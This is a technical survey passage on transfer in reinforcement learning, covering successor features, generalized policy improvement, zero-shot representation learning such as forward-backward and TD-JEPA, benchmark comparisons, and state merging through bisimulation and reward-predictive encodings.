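A similar experiment by Reinke and Alameda-Pineda gave a more mixed result. The objects had a colour and a shape, and the agents faced 300 tasks. Agents with four learned features did slightly better than an agent that had the exact features but had to learn each task's reward, and clearly worse than the best agent, which received both the features and the reward function. Agents with eight learned features did less well than those with four. In a second environment, where a car-like agent earned rewards for keeping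 certain distances from three markers, agents with learned features did worse than plain Q-learning.

Barreto and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with two joints. The agent trained on four of twelve target positions. Its base features measured how close the tip of the arm was to each target, and w picked out the current one. As the agent learned each training task, it also got better at the others, including the eight it never trained on.

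The bound is too loose to predict this success. Any two of these tasks are √2 apart, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of at least 28, while no policy could lose more than 10. But the designers had included the distances to the eight test targets in φ from the start, so the agent was transferring to new goals that its features already covered.

### When the best policy changes

A stored ψ describes what happens under one policy. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) illustrates this with two small MDPs that have the same transitions but different rewards. The best action differs only in the second state, but the successor features of the best policy also differ in the first, because they sum over everything that comes later.

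One experiment tested an agent with a single set of successor features, ψ, on a ten-by-ten grid whose goal moved from corner to corner. After each move, the agent reset its reward weights and kept its ψ. It averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a similar agent that learned action values directly. This worked because the agent went back to exploring at random whenever the goal moved. In another run, where it took a random action 30% of the time throughout, it learned to reach the first goal but then hit the 200-step limit on the others. It succeeded again only when a goal like the first came back.

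Lehnert and colleagues concluded that successor features are suitable for transfer between tasks with different optimal policies only as a starting point for further learning. Lehnert and Littman later studied reward-predictive representations, which merge states instead.

A single ψ describes the old policy it was learned for, not the best policy for a new reward. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) largely overcomes this limitation. The agent stores a separate ψ for each old policy, and each ψ only has to be accurate about its own policy. When Barreto and colleagues switched GPI off in the four-rooms environment, their agent started ahead of policy reuse but ended up at about the same level. With GPI, it stayed ahead.

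GPI still misses routes like the one worth 2.26. One remedy is to store a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible w, called a convex coverage set. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes that this set often grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper builds on the option keyboard, in which the agent learns to change the weights it gives to GPI from one state to the next. In the grid, the agent could use the weights for "red" until both red objects are gone and then the weights for "blue", which produces the best route from the same two stored policies. Alegre and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds a set of policies, no larger than the convex coverage set, from which the option keyboard can solve every linear task optimally. The option keyboard can also solve some tasks with nonlinear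 rewards. Its drawback is that the agent must learn how to choose the weights.

GPI also depends on accurate estimates of ψ. The usual learning rule compares the current prediction with a target that contains the next prediction, but adjusts only the current one. With neural networks, this can oscillate or diverge. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, adjust both predictions, and their method had the highest final return in all five environments tested. They also proved a convergence result for a version that draws tasks at random, but their main experiments presented tasks one after another. All the tasks share the same dynamics and φ.

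### When the reward is not linear

For a reward outside the span of the features, an agent can use the best linear approximation. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda measured how this affects performance by giving each combination of colour and shape its own reward and varying how badly a weighted sum fitted those rewards. They compared ordinary successor features with their own method, which predicts how often each combination will occur. The two methods did about equally well when the average error of the linear fit was 0.125, but when it was 1.625, agents using ordinary successor features earned less than half as much reward as those using the other method.

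Their method did better even when the rewards were linear. They suspect that its predictions are easier for a function approximator to learn, since it also did better on single tasks, where there was nothing to transfer.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's method makes the prediction problem larger. For continuous features such as distances, they divided each feature into 11 intervals and made separate predictions for each feature. This is enough if the reward is a sum of one function per feature, such as a preferred distance from each marker. If the reward depends on combinations of distances, the agent needs a prediction for every combination of intervals, or 1,331 predictions for three features and more than 25 billion for ten.

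### When the environment changes

If someone builds a wall across the grid, the old policies may collect different objects, or the same ones later, so the stored ψ are wrong even if the goal is the same. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) treats each old ψ as a noisy measurement of the new one and corrects it as data arrive. This gives the agent a head start if the two environments are similar.

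Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, apply the trick behind successor features a second time. They write the probability of each transition as a weighted sum as well:

p(s′ | s, a) = χ(s, a, s′)·u

The vector χ contains features of the dynamics, and u says how much each one counts in the current environment. In a grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, for instance, u would reflect how often it slips. Value then takes the form

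Q(s, a) = uᵀτ(s, a)w

where τ is a table with one row for each dynamics feature and one column for each base feature. The agent can change u when the environment changes and w when the goal does. This is exact if the agent learned τ under the current dynamics. Otherwise the formula uses the new dynamics only for the first step and the old ones after that.

Their version of the transfer bound includes this error and grows quickly with it. Suppose φmax and the length of w are both 1, γ = 0.9, and the transition probabilities in a stored environment differ from the new ones by a total of 0.01 in every state. One term of the bound alone is then 18, although no policy can have a value above 10.

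The experiment used a three-by-four grid with one blocked cell, one good exit and one bad exit. Nikulski and colleagues trained the agent on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty per step, then tested it on 620 combinations, nearly all of them new. The agent chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a baseline that trained on the same four combinations but did not model the dynamics separately. A version of the agent trained with only one penalty per step reached 91.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from modelling the dynamics. The grid has only eleven open cells, so the gap of 6.9 percentage points between the agent and the baseline is less than one cell per test.

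In these tests the agent received the true values of u and w. The method also needs φ and χ to express every reward and every set of transition probabilities as weighted sums. Nikulski and colleagues supplied the features and left learning them to future work.

### When the features change

All these methods keep φ fixed once the agent starts storing policies. Suppose the agent with the coloured grid needs a new feature for "red and round". None of its stored ψ has an entry for this feature, and the agent generally can't compute one from the entries for colour and shape, because they don't contain information about combinations. It has to learn the missing entry separately for each stored policy, so a library of 250 policies requires 250 new value functions.

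There is one kind of change that costs almost nothing. If every new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, so that φ′ = Aφ for some fixed matrix A, then the same matrix converts the successor features:

ψ′ = E[Aφₜ₊₁ + γAφₜ₊₂ + …] = Aψ

For instance, if (1, red, round) replaces (red, blue, round, square), the agent only has to add the old entries for red and blue to get the first new entry. But it can update its library without further learning only when the new features express no rewards that the old ones couldn't.

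Replacing all of φ is worse, because every entry of every ψ then refers to a feature the agent no longer measures. Multiplying an old ψ by new task weights gives a meaningless number. The agent may also need to keep its old features for a while, since it works out what an old policy would do by multiplying that policy's ψ by the policy's original weights. If it discards the old features too early, it can't relearn that policy's successor features.

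A neural network that keeps adjusting φ causes the same problem gradually, since each adjustment leaves the stored ψ slightly out of date. Barreto and colleagues avoided this by learning φ from the first 20 tasks and then freezing it. They recognised that an agent could keep refining φ, but would have to weigh the benefit against the work of updating its successor features. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda point out that frozen features may represent rewards poorly if later tasks are nonlinear in new ways. To keep ψ accurate, an agent that relies on a library of old policies has good reason to settle on its features early, often before it knows most of the rewards it will face.

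## Learning base features from the environment's dynamics

Zero-shot reinforcement learning fixes the features even earlier, before the agent knows any reward. As Touati, Rapin and Ollivier defined it in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), the agent first learns a compact representation of the environment from transitions (s, a, s′) without rewards. Once it receives a reward function, it must choose a policy using only elementary computation, without planning. Ideally, this policy does about as well as one trained on the same data with the rewards included.

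Listing every possible reward function to some precision and learning the best policy for each would work only with unlimited resources, so a practical method has to exploit what the tasks have in common. For instance, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c already knows something about getting from a to c.

Most methods build on universal successor features. The agent trains one network, ψ(s, a, z), for a whole family of policies instead of storing a separate ψ for each. The task vector z holds the task weights and also identifies a policy, πz, which always takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z. During training, the agent draws random task vectors and adjusts the network until ψ(s, a, z)·z satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward φ·z. When the agent is given a real reward function, it finds z by least squares, typically from a few thousand states labelled with their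 rewards, and follows πz.

The base features φ still have to be chosen, a problem that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) calls "the curse of φ". The features need their own training objective, and the agent may not be able to estimate their successor features accurately.

### Slowly varying features

One option is to choose features that change as little as possible from one step to the next. The agent takes the transitions in its data and minimizes the average of

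‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

while keeping the features uncorrelated and the mean square of each equal to 1. Without these constraints, every feature would become a constant.

The solutions are called Laplacian eigenfunctions. Let P₀ be the table of transition probabilities under the policy that collected the data. The Laplacian is Δ = I − P₀, where I is the identity matrix, and Δ\* is the same operator for the process run backwards in time. An eigenfunction of an operator is a function that the operator only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ\* with the smallest eigenvalues.

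Take a corridor of four cells in which the agent steps left or right at random, staying where it is if it walks into an end wall. The four eigenfunctions are:

| Feature | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean squared change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left to right | 1.31 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.31 | 0.59 |
| Ends against middle | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alternating | 0.54 | −1.31 | 1.31 | −0.54 | 3.41 |

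Suppose the agent keeps the constant and the left-to-right feature, and the goal is to be in cell 3. The least-squares fit gives the four cells rewards of 0.07, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.43, so the agent walks to cell 4 and stays there, pushing against the wall. It earns nothing, although stepping in and out of cell 3 would earn a reward every other step. Adding the ends-against-middle feature changes the fitted rewards to −0.18, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.18. The agent now goes back and forth between cells 2 and 3, which is the best it can do.

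### Factorizing future visits

Laplacian features describe how states follow one another under the policy that collected the data. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, cover many policies at once. They approximate the successor measure, Mπ(s, a, s⁺), which is the expected discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ after taking action a in state s and then following π. An agent that knows these numbers can evaluate the policy under any reward:

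Qπ(s, a) = Σ Mπ(s, a, s⁺) r(s⁺)

where the sum runs over all states s⁺. For the coloured grid, with 400 states and four actions, M would be a table of 640,000 numbers for each policy. The forward-backward method replaces the table with a product of two vectors of length d:

Mπz(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

Here ρ(s⁺) is the share of the data in state s⁺. With d = 50, F and B together need 100,000 numbers for one policy. F summarizes where the agent will go from s. B(s⁺) can be thought of as summarizing the possible routes to s⁺ (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

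Substituting the product into the sum gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·zᵣ, where the task vector is

zᵣ = E[r(s)B(s)]

averaged over states in the data. The agent sets z = zᵣ and takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. If the goal is simply to reach state g, the task vector is B(g).

The agent trains both networks on transitions without rewards, by minimizing

E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)·B(s′)]

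Here s⁺ is a random state from the data and a′ is the action that πz takes in s′. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which training treats as fixed. The squared term keeps each prediction consistent with the prediction one step later. The last term raises the predicted visits to s′, the state the agent reached. An additional penalty keeps the entries of B uncorrelated.

Because one loss trains F and B together, φ needs no separate objective. If the factorization were exact, the agent would have an optimal policy for every reward. But Touati and colleagues point out that with finite d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the linear span of B. They also show that F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B, so the method still uses a fixed set of base features but learns them differently.

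### Predicting the agent's own encodings

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to predict its own future encodings. A state encoder, written e here, provides the input for control, and a task encoder provides the base features φ. In the paper's example of a robot moving through a building, e might record joint positions and speeds, while φ records the building's layout.

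A predictor T takes the encoded state, an action and a task vector, and learns to output the successor features of φ. For each transition in a data set without rewards, the loss is

‖T(e(s), a, z) − φ(s′) − γT(e(s′), a′, z)‖²

Training adjusts e and T in the first term and holds the other two terms fixed. A mirror-image loss, with its own predictor, trains φ to predict future values of e. A penalty also keeps the features in each encoder from duplicating one another. Since T estimates successor features, the agent can choose actions in the usual way, by maximizing T·z.

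A constant encoder would make prediction trivial. Bagatella and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the method avoids learning one if the encoders start out varied and the predictors learn faster than the encoders. They also proved that its updates reduce the error in a low-rank factorization of the successor measure, which makes the method close to the forward-backward approach. The second proof assumes that a step from one state to another is as likely as the reverse, which isn't true of a robot that falls over more easily than it gets up.

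### From 2022 to 2026 on the benchmarks

In 2022, Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these methods. They compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of learning φ for successor features, using 13 simulated control tasks and several data sets. Forward-backward representations did best, reaching 85% of the score of an agent trained with the rewards on the same data, provided the data were good. Laplacian eigenfunctions also did well. The other features, including those trained to reconstruct the state or predict the next one, gave inconsistent results.

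Bagatella and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2025, with 65 tasks. One group consisted of locomotion and navigation tasks with a maximum return of 1,000. The other consisted of mazes and object manipulation, scored by success rate. The agents received either readings of the simulated body and its surroundings or only images:

| Method | Return, readings | Return, images | Success, readings | Success, images |
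|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 15% | 31% |
| HILP | 620 | 391 | 38% | 33% |
| Forward-backward | 648 | 456 | 39% | 40% |
| BYOL-γ | 645 | 582 | 30% | 42% |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38% | 41% |

HILP learns features in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. BYOL-γ predicts future encodings under the policy that collected the data, whereas TD-JEPA predicts them under the policies the agent is learning. TD-JEPA's clearest advantage is in locomotion from images. With readings as input, the methods perform much more similarly, except that the Laplacian features do poorly on mazes and manipulation.

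The methods differed widely on individual tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task with two cubes and readings as input, HILP succeeded 20% of the time and TD-JEPA 4%. In one maze with exploratory data, forward-backward representations succeeded 52% of the time and TD-JEPA 20%. Di Ventura and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough for them to compute every error exactly. The methods' total errors were comparable but came from different sources, such as misrepresenting the reward or misestimating future visits.

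Scores from different papers also aren't comparable. TD-JEPA averaged 785 on the simulated walker in its own paper but 316 in *SUAF* by Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026). Architecture and tuning greatly affect scores, and Bagatella and colleagues found that their set-up improved some older methods' image-based scores by factors of 1.3 to 2.4.

### Which features are best on average?

These benchmarks compare features that researchers chose on partly heuristic grounds. Ollivier instead asked which base features give the best average performance on rewards that nobody has chosen yet, and answered this for three families of random tasks:

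- dense rewards, with an independent Gaussian random number for every pair of a state and an action;
- a single goal, with a reward at one randomly chosen pair and none elsewhere;
- scattered rewards, at a random number of randomly chosen pairs, with random sizes and signs.

The best features turned out to be the same for all three.

The proof assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy π₀, such as the one that collected the data. At each step, the agent pays a penalty equal to T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and π₀, which measures how far apart the two are. When T is large, the agent should shift probability towards actions with a high advantage:

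A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much its value exceeds the average value under π₀ in a given state. An error that raises the value of every action in a state equally does no harm, so the loss from imperfect features depends only on the squared error in the advantage.

We can treat each feature as a reward and compute its advantages. If the features are uncorrelated and of equal size, the expected improvement over π₀ for dense rewards and single goals is proportional to the sum of the features' mean squared advantages. The best features are therefore the rewards for which the choice of action matters most. Scattered rewards add another term but lead to the same best features.

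In the simplest case, where the environment is deterministic and γ is close to 1, these are the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues of

Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\*

With a discount factor, Δ = I − γP₀, and its inverse adds up the whole discounted future:

Δ⁻¹ = I + γP₀ + γ²P₀² + …

The operator (Δ⁻¹)\* does the same for the time-reversed process. Large eigenvalues correspond to broad variations across the environment. When γ is close to 0, the best features are instead those that vary most sharply, because the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its available actions.

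If the rewards in the corridor depend only on the cell, we can calculate how useful each feature is. As γ approaches 1, the mean squared advantage is 5.83 for the left-to-right feature, 1 for ends against middle and 0.17 for the alternating one. The constant contributes nothing, since an equal reward everywhere gives no reason to prefer any action. Averaged over random rewards, the left-to-right feature alone provides 83% of the available improvement, although an agent that uses only this feature to look for cell 3 ends up at cell 4.

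Laplacian features come in the same order here, because a random walk in the corridor has the same statistics forwards and backwards. In general they differ from Ollivier's, because the Laplacian method averages the forward and backward versions of a single step, while Ollivier's operator adds up all future steps before averaging the two directions. The results are the same if the process is reversible, but a process is never reversible when the state includes speed. For example, a car moving forwards can't return to its previous position and speed in one step.

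This can matter a lot in a one-way loop of cells, where the agent can either move forwards or wait, and π₀ does each half the time. The Laplacian criterion still ranks the slowest features first. But the agent will pass through every cell anyway, so its only decision is where to wait. With γ close to 1, it should wait if the reward in its current cell is above the loop's average. Every non-constant feature of a given size then has the same mean squared advantage, however sharply it varies, so there is no reason to prefer slow ones.

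Forward-backward representations also differ from the optimum. They approximate Δ⁻¹ by a product and use only one factor, B, as features, whereas the best features would be closer to the symmetric part of that product. Ollivier suggests that both methods did well in 2022 because they came closest to the optimum among those tested.

The result holds up to an error of order 1/T², and nobody knows how well it describes agents that move far from their reference policy. Ollivier also gave no algorithm for learning the features. For dense rewards and single goals, they can't be learned by minimizing the average squared error in the Bellman equation, because that error depends only on the number of independent features.

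Tang and colleagues introduced a learning method in November 2026. They split the advantage into an immediate part, which the agent can calculate directly from the reward, and a delayed part, which they compress. Compressing both parts together leaves a worst-case error until the number of features reaches the number of states multiplied by one less than the number of actions, which would be 1,200 for the coloured grid. Their agent trains one network on present states and actions and another on future ones, making the two outputs as correlated as possible after removing whatever the present state alone predicts.

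The methods were compared in three small environments by the share of the possible improvement over the original policy that each achieved. On one set of tasks, the proposed method achieved 87%, 64% and 30%, while the best of the others achieved 47%, 39% and 9%. On the other set, it was well behind TD-JEPA in two environments, with 77% against 99% and 51% against 90%. On the larger control benchmarks, it was competitive but not consistently the best, so its stronger theory has not yet led to clearly better performance.

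### Goals that depend on a small detail

A set of features can be best on average and still omit a fact that a particular goal depends on. For example, if a pedestrian wanders at random along a street of 100 cells and a signal changes every ten steps on average, the Laplacian criterion ranks 20 features of the pedestrian's position ahead of the first feature that records the signal. A goal such as "be at the crossing when the signal is green" also needs features that combine position and signal, which rank even lower.

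The agent cannot recover the lost distinction by choosing actions better. Ollivier proved in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (2025) that when several rewards share a task vector, the best single policy for them is the best policy for their average. In the corridor, a reward of 1 in cell 3 and a reward of 0.41 in cell 4 have the same weight on the left-to-right feature, so an agent that keeps only this feature has to treat them as the same task.

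More features would help only if the agent could use them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that encoders trained on images often responded to parts of the picture unrelated to the dynamics. They compared versions of HILP on a task where a simulated walker had to stand. With images as input, the agent's predicted rewards still rose with the true return, but its predicted values did so only weakly. In this case, the base features had kept the information needed to predict rewards, and the problem was mainly in the successor features.

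Sun and colleagues improved the predictions by training the encoder separately to predict the next encoding and to infer which action came between two observations. This focuses the encoder on the walker's body. However, inferring actions doesn't train the encoder to record things the agent doesn't affect, such as a traffic signal.

Features also can't capture a distinction that never appears in the data. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained forward-backward representations for a four-legged robot that had to collect its own experience. When it explored by following random task vectors, the data became less varied and the robot dragged its feet. Sending it towards states rare in its data gave better results, and the policies ran on a real robot without further training. The researchers also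 added a reward for natural movement, so the method did not rely on the dynamics alone.

The usual set-up also assumes that someone can supply a sample of states with their rewards. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) consider an agent that must discover the reward by acting. Their agent follows task vectors expected to lead to either high rewards or features whose weights are still uncertain, which they demonstrate in a nine-by-nine grid. If the agent's features describe position but not speed, it need not explore different speeds, which they consider an advantage. But if the reward does depend on speed, the agent will have no reason to try different speeds to find it.

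### Making room for more detail

One reply is to let later features depend on earlier ones, as in the autoregressive features that Ollivier mentions. For instance, once the agent knows that the goal is in the right half of the corridor, its next feature can distinguish cell 3 from cell 4 without also describing the left half.

Another reply is to keep many more features and choose the training tasks better. Most methods draw z uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, showed why this works badly when z is long. For a random task, the expected variance in return between policies is

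(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

where the λs measure how much the policies differ along each independent direction of feature space. If their total stays the same, going from 50 features to 1,000 cuts the variance by a factor of 20. Most random tasks then give nearly equal returns to good and bad policies, and the agent has little to learn from.

Bendib and colleagues take random stretches of behaviour from the data, add up the discounted features along each, and scale the result to length 1 to get a task vector that rewards similar behaviour. They fit a distribution to many of these vectors and draw the training tasks from it. Performance rose by an average of 20% across seven methods and three simulated bodies. With 750 or 1,000 features, the original methods almost failed on two of the bodies, while the new versions remained fairly stable. Mixing uniformly sampled tasks back in generally made the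 results worse.

This makes a large set of features more usable, so they can capture more detail. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that it still can't represent rewards outside the span of those features. It may also neglect useful behaviour that is rare in the data. The experiments covered only locomotion tasks such as walking, running and jumping, which depend on large body movements, so they don't test a goal like waiting for a green signal.

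Ollivier's direct approach lets a designer choose a family of random rewards and train the features to maximize the expected return on it. The family could consist of smooth rewards, isolated goals or a mixture. But choosing sparser rewards may not be enough to preserve small details, because with strong regularization, single goals and dense random rewards lead to the same best features. To move the signal ahead of the 20 position features, the designer would have to make rewards that depend on the signal more common in training, which requires knowing something about the goals in advance.

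## Merging states according to reward

An agent that already has a goal can use the reward to decide which details to record. In the coloured grid, an agent that earns reward only for red objects does not need to record which blue ones remain, so it can merge states that differ only in their blue objects. Merging speeds up learning, because whatever the agent learns in one state then applies to every state merged with it. But a later goal may depend on a difference the agent no longer records.

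### Five levels of detail

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman set out a hierarchy of conditions that two states might have to meet before an agent merges them. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list the five levels and what each guarantees, both for planning in the merged MDP and for Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience:

| Merged states share | What the agent loses | Planning | Q-learning |
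|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions, for every action | Differences that never affect reward | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Where each action leads | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under the best policy | How good other policies are | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | How bad the other actions are | Optimal | Values may never settle, but the policy they imply is optimal |
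| The best action | How much the state is worth | Can fail | Can fail |

Each level allows at least as much merging as the one above it. Walsh and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a grid but can take two useless actions. One changes a colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and the other advances a counter, with a fixed penalty. An agent at the third level has to record the colour, because the colour affects the value of a bad action. An agent at the fourth level can ignore the colour, since it should never take that action. With 100 colours and 100 counter values, each cell of the grid corresponds to 10,000 states before merging, 100 at the third level and one at the fourth.

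The last level goes wrong because planning depends on the values of states. Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, each with a lever. Pulling the lever brings a reward of 10 in the first room and 1 in the second. Pulling the lever is the best action in both rooms, so the agent merges them and gives them a single value. If entering the second room also brings a reward of 1, the agent will go there and miss the reward of 10.

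### Bisimulation

The condition at the top of the hierarchy is known as bisimulation. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group G of bisimilar states,

r(s, a) = r(t, a)

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

where P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state is in G. The definition looks circular, but one can find the groups by starting with a single group and splitting it until both conditions hold.

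Careless merging can produce states that aren't Markov. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), which reports work done between 2018 and 2021, gives an example. The agent's first action takes it to one of two states, and the same second action then earns a reward of 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the agent merges these two states, the reward for the second action depends on the first action, which the merged state doesn't record.

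Suppose that in the coloured grid, a coin toss before each episode decides which of the two red objects is round, and a second toss does the same for the blue ones. A full description needs the agent's position, the remaining objects and the results of both tosses, so there are at most 25 × 16 × 4 = 1,600 states. If the goal is to collect red objects, only the agent's position and the remaining red objects matter, and once both red objects are gone, the position no longer matters either. Bisimulation therefore leaves at most 3 × 25 + 1 = 76 states, none of which includes shape.

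Exact bisimulation is brittle, because two states with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 have to stay separate. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact methods offer no opportunity to merge anything where no two situations are quite alike, and study merging states that are merely similar. A bisimulation metric measures how similar they are:

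d(s, t) = maxₐ [(1 − c)|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))]

The first part compares immediate rewards. The second compares the distributions over next states, using the Wasserstein distance W. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance d it moves. The constant c, between 0 and 1, works much like the discount factor. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, two states bring identical rewards except for a single difference of 1. With c = 0.9, their distance is 0.1 if the difference comes immediately and about 0.035 if it comes ten steps later. Bisimilar states have a distance of zero.

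### Deep bisimulation for control

Computing this metric directly is impractical when the states are images. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to encode images so that the distance between two encodings approximates the bisimulation distance between the states. They called this method deep bisimulation for control. They were motivated by the example of a self-driving car, whose cameras mostly record things that don't matter for driving, such as clouds and the details of buildings. A network that has to reconstruct its input must encode these things too.

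The agent stores its experience and repeatedly draws pairs of transitions from it. If e is the encoder, the loss for a pair is

(‖e(sᵢ) − e(sⱼ)‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ))²

Here P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are predictions of the next encoding, made by a second network that learns the environment's dynamics. Each prediction is a normal distribution, for which the distance W₂ has a simple formula. Training adjusts the encoder in the first term and holds the predictions fixed. If two images bring the same reward and lead to similar futures, their encodings move closer together, however different the images look. The loss uses the actions the agent took, so it avoids searching for the action that makes two states differ most. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns the policy from the encodings, and its value estimates also help train the encoder.

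Zhang and colleagues tested deep bisimulation on simulated bodies such as a walker and a cheetah. With plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When they added moving coloured circles, the other methods got worse but deep bisimulation did not. With natural video playing in the background, it did substantially better than all the others. In a highway simulator with 20 other vehicles, their agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic without the extra loss and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own next encodings. But DeepMDP's crashes were less severe, and the training curves came from only three runs.

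They also proved that merging states within a small distance ε changes the optimal value by at most

2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c))

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no bisimulation distance exceeds 1, so ε = 0.01 is small. Yet with γ = c = 0.9, the bound is still 2, a fifth of the highest value a state can have. The main evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

### When every reward is the same

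Deep bisimulation compares rewards under the agent's current policy, which causes problems when rewards are rare. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) showed that if every state brings the same reward under that policy, the distance between any two states is zero. In the coloured grid, every reward is 0 until the agent finds its first red object, so the loss is lowest when all states have the same encoding. The policy then cannot act differently in different places, which makes it harder to find the reward that would separate the states.

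For deterministic transitions, they proved that the average distance between two randomly chosen states equals the average difference in their rewards divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight the metric gives to the future. If one state in 1,000 brings a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the average distance is about 0.02 out of a possible 10. The original metric doesn't collapse like this, because it considers every action and not only those the policy would take. But an agent that has never received a reward can't estimate that metric either.

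Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed two remedies. The first is a curiosity bonus, a reward for reaching states the agent predicted badly. The second, which Sun and colleagues also use, is to train the encoder to infer the agent's actions, which requires no reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also limited the size of the encodings, which otherwise sometimes grew without bound. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart but earned a reward only while the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. Deep bisimulation struggled even without distractions. Soft actor-critic succeeded until the researchers added irrelevant random numbers to its input, but the improved version of deep bisimulation solved the task even with those numbers. In another test, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, every method without the curiosity bonus earned almost nothing.

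With so many additions, it is hard to tell how much the bisimulation loss contributes. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares five such methods across 370 combinations of tasks and noise. The metrics improved returns and noise filtering only marginally. Most of the benefit disappeared when the baseline agents also used layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale, and learned to predict their own next encodings. So although ignoring distractions is valuable, an agent may not need a bisimulation metric to do it.

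### Predicting every reward sequence

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, asked which ways of merging states remain useful when the task changes. They call an encoding reward-maximizing if an agent can use it to find the best policy. It is reward-predictive if an agent can use it to predict the expected rewards for any sequence of actions, whether or not the actions are good ones:

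E[(r₁, …, rₙ) | s, a₁, …, aₙ] = f(e(s), a₁, …, aₙ)

Merging bisimilar states always meets this condition. In a three-by-three grid where the agent earns a reward for entering the right-hand column, moving right is the best action everywhere, so a reward-maximizing encoding can merge all nine cells into one state. A reward-predictive encoding needs three states, one per column, because the column determines how many moves to the right it takes to earn the reward. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) gives an example in which the goal moves to the middle column. An agent with the three-state encoding can then learn to move left from the right-hand column, but an agent with the one-state encoding can't tell which side of the goal it is on.

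Lehnert and colleagues tried all 21,147 ways of merging nine states, on three kinds of problem. They scored each merging on one task, by its prediction errors and by the reward it led to, and tested the top 5% on each score on other tasks with different rewards and transitions. The mergings chosen for low prediction errors led to more reward on the new tasks than those chosen for reward on the first. This also held in mazes where any merging loses information, although the advantage shrank when they allowed only three merged states.

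In a second experiment, each of 20 tasks had one of two hidden structures that determined which states were equivalent. The agent could keep a library of encodings. It earned the highest possible reward with just two reward-predictive encodings but needed at least four or five reward-maximizing ones. At some settings, it stored a new reward-maximizing encoding for almost every task.

In the third experiment, the agent had to discover the rewards and transitions by acting, which is closer to ordinary learning. It faced five mazes in turn, each with 200 states, half of which were redundant because of an irrelevant detail such as whether a light was on. The agent learned one encoding that ignored the light and another that ignored a colour, then reused them in the last three mazes and solved these faster. It could reuse them even when the new maze mirrored the old one and the best action was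 different in every cell. The agent with reward-maximizing encodings reused one only when a task repeated exactly. Reusing successor features, which depend on the old policy and transitions, made learning slower than starting from scratch.

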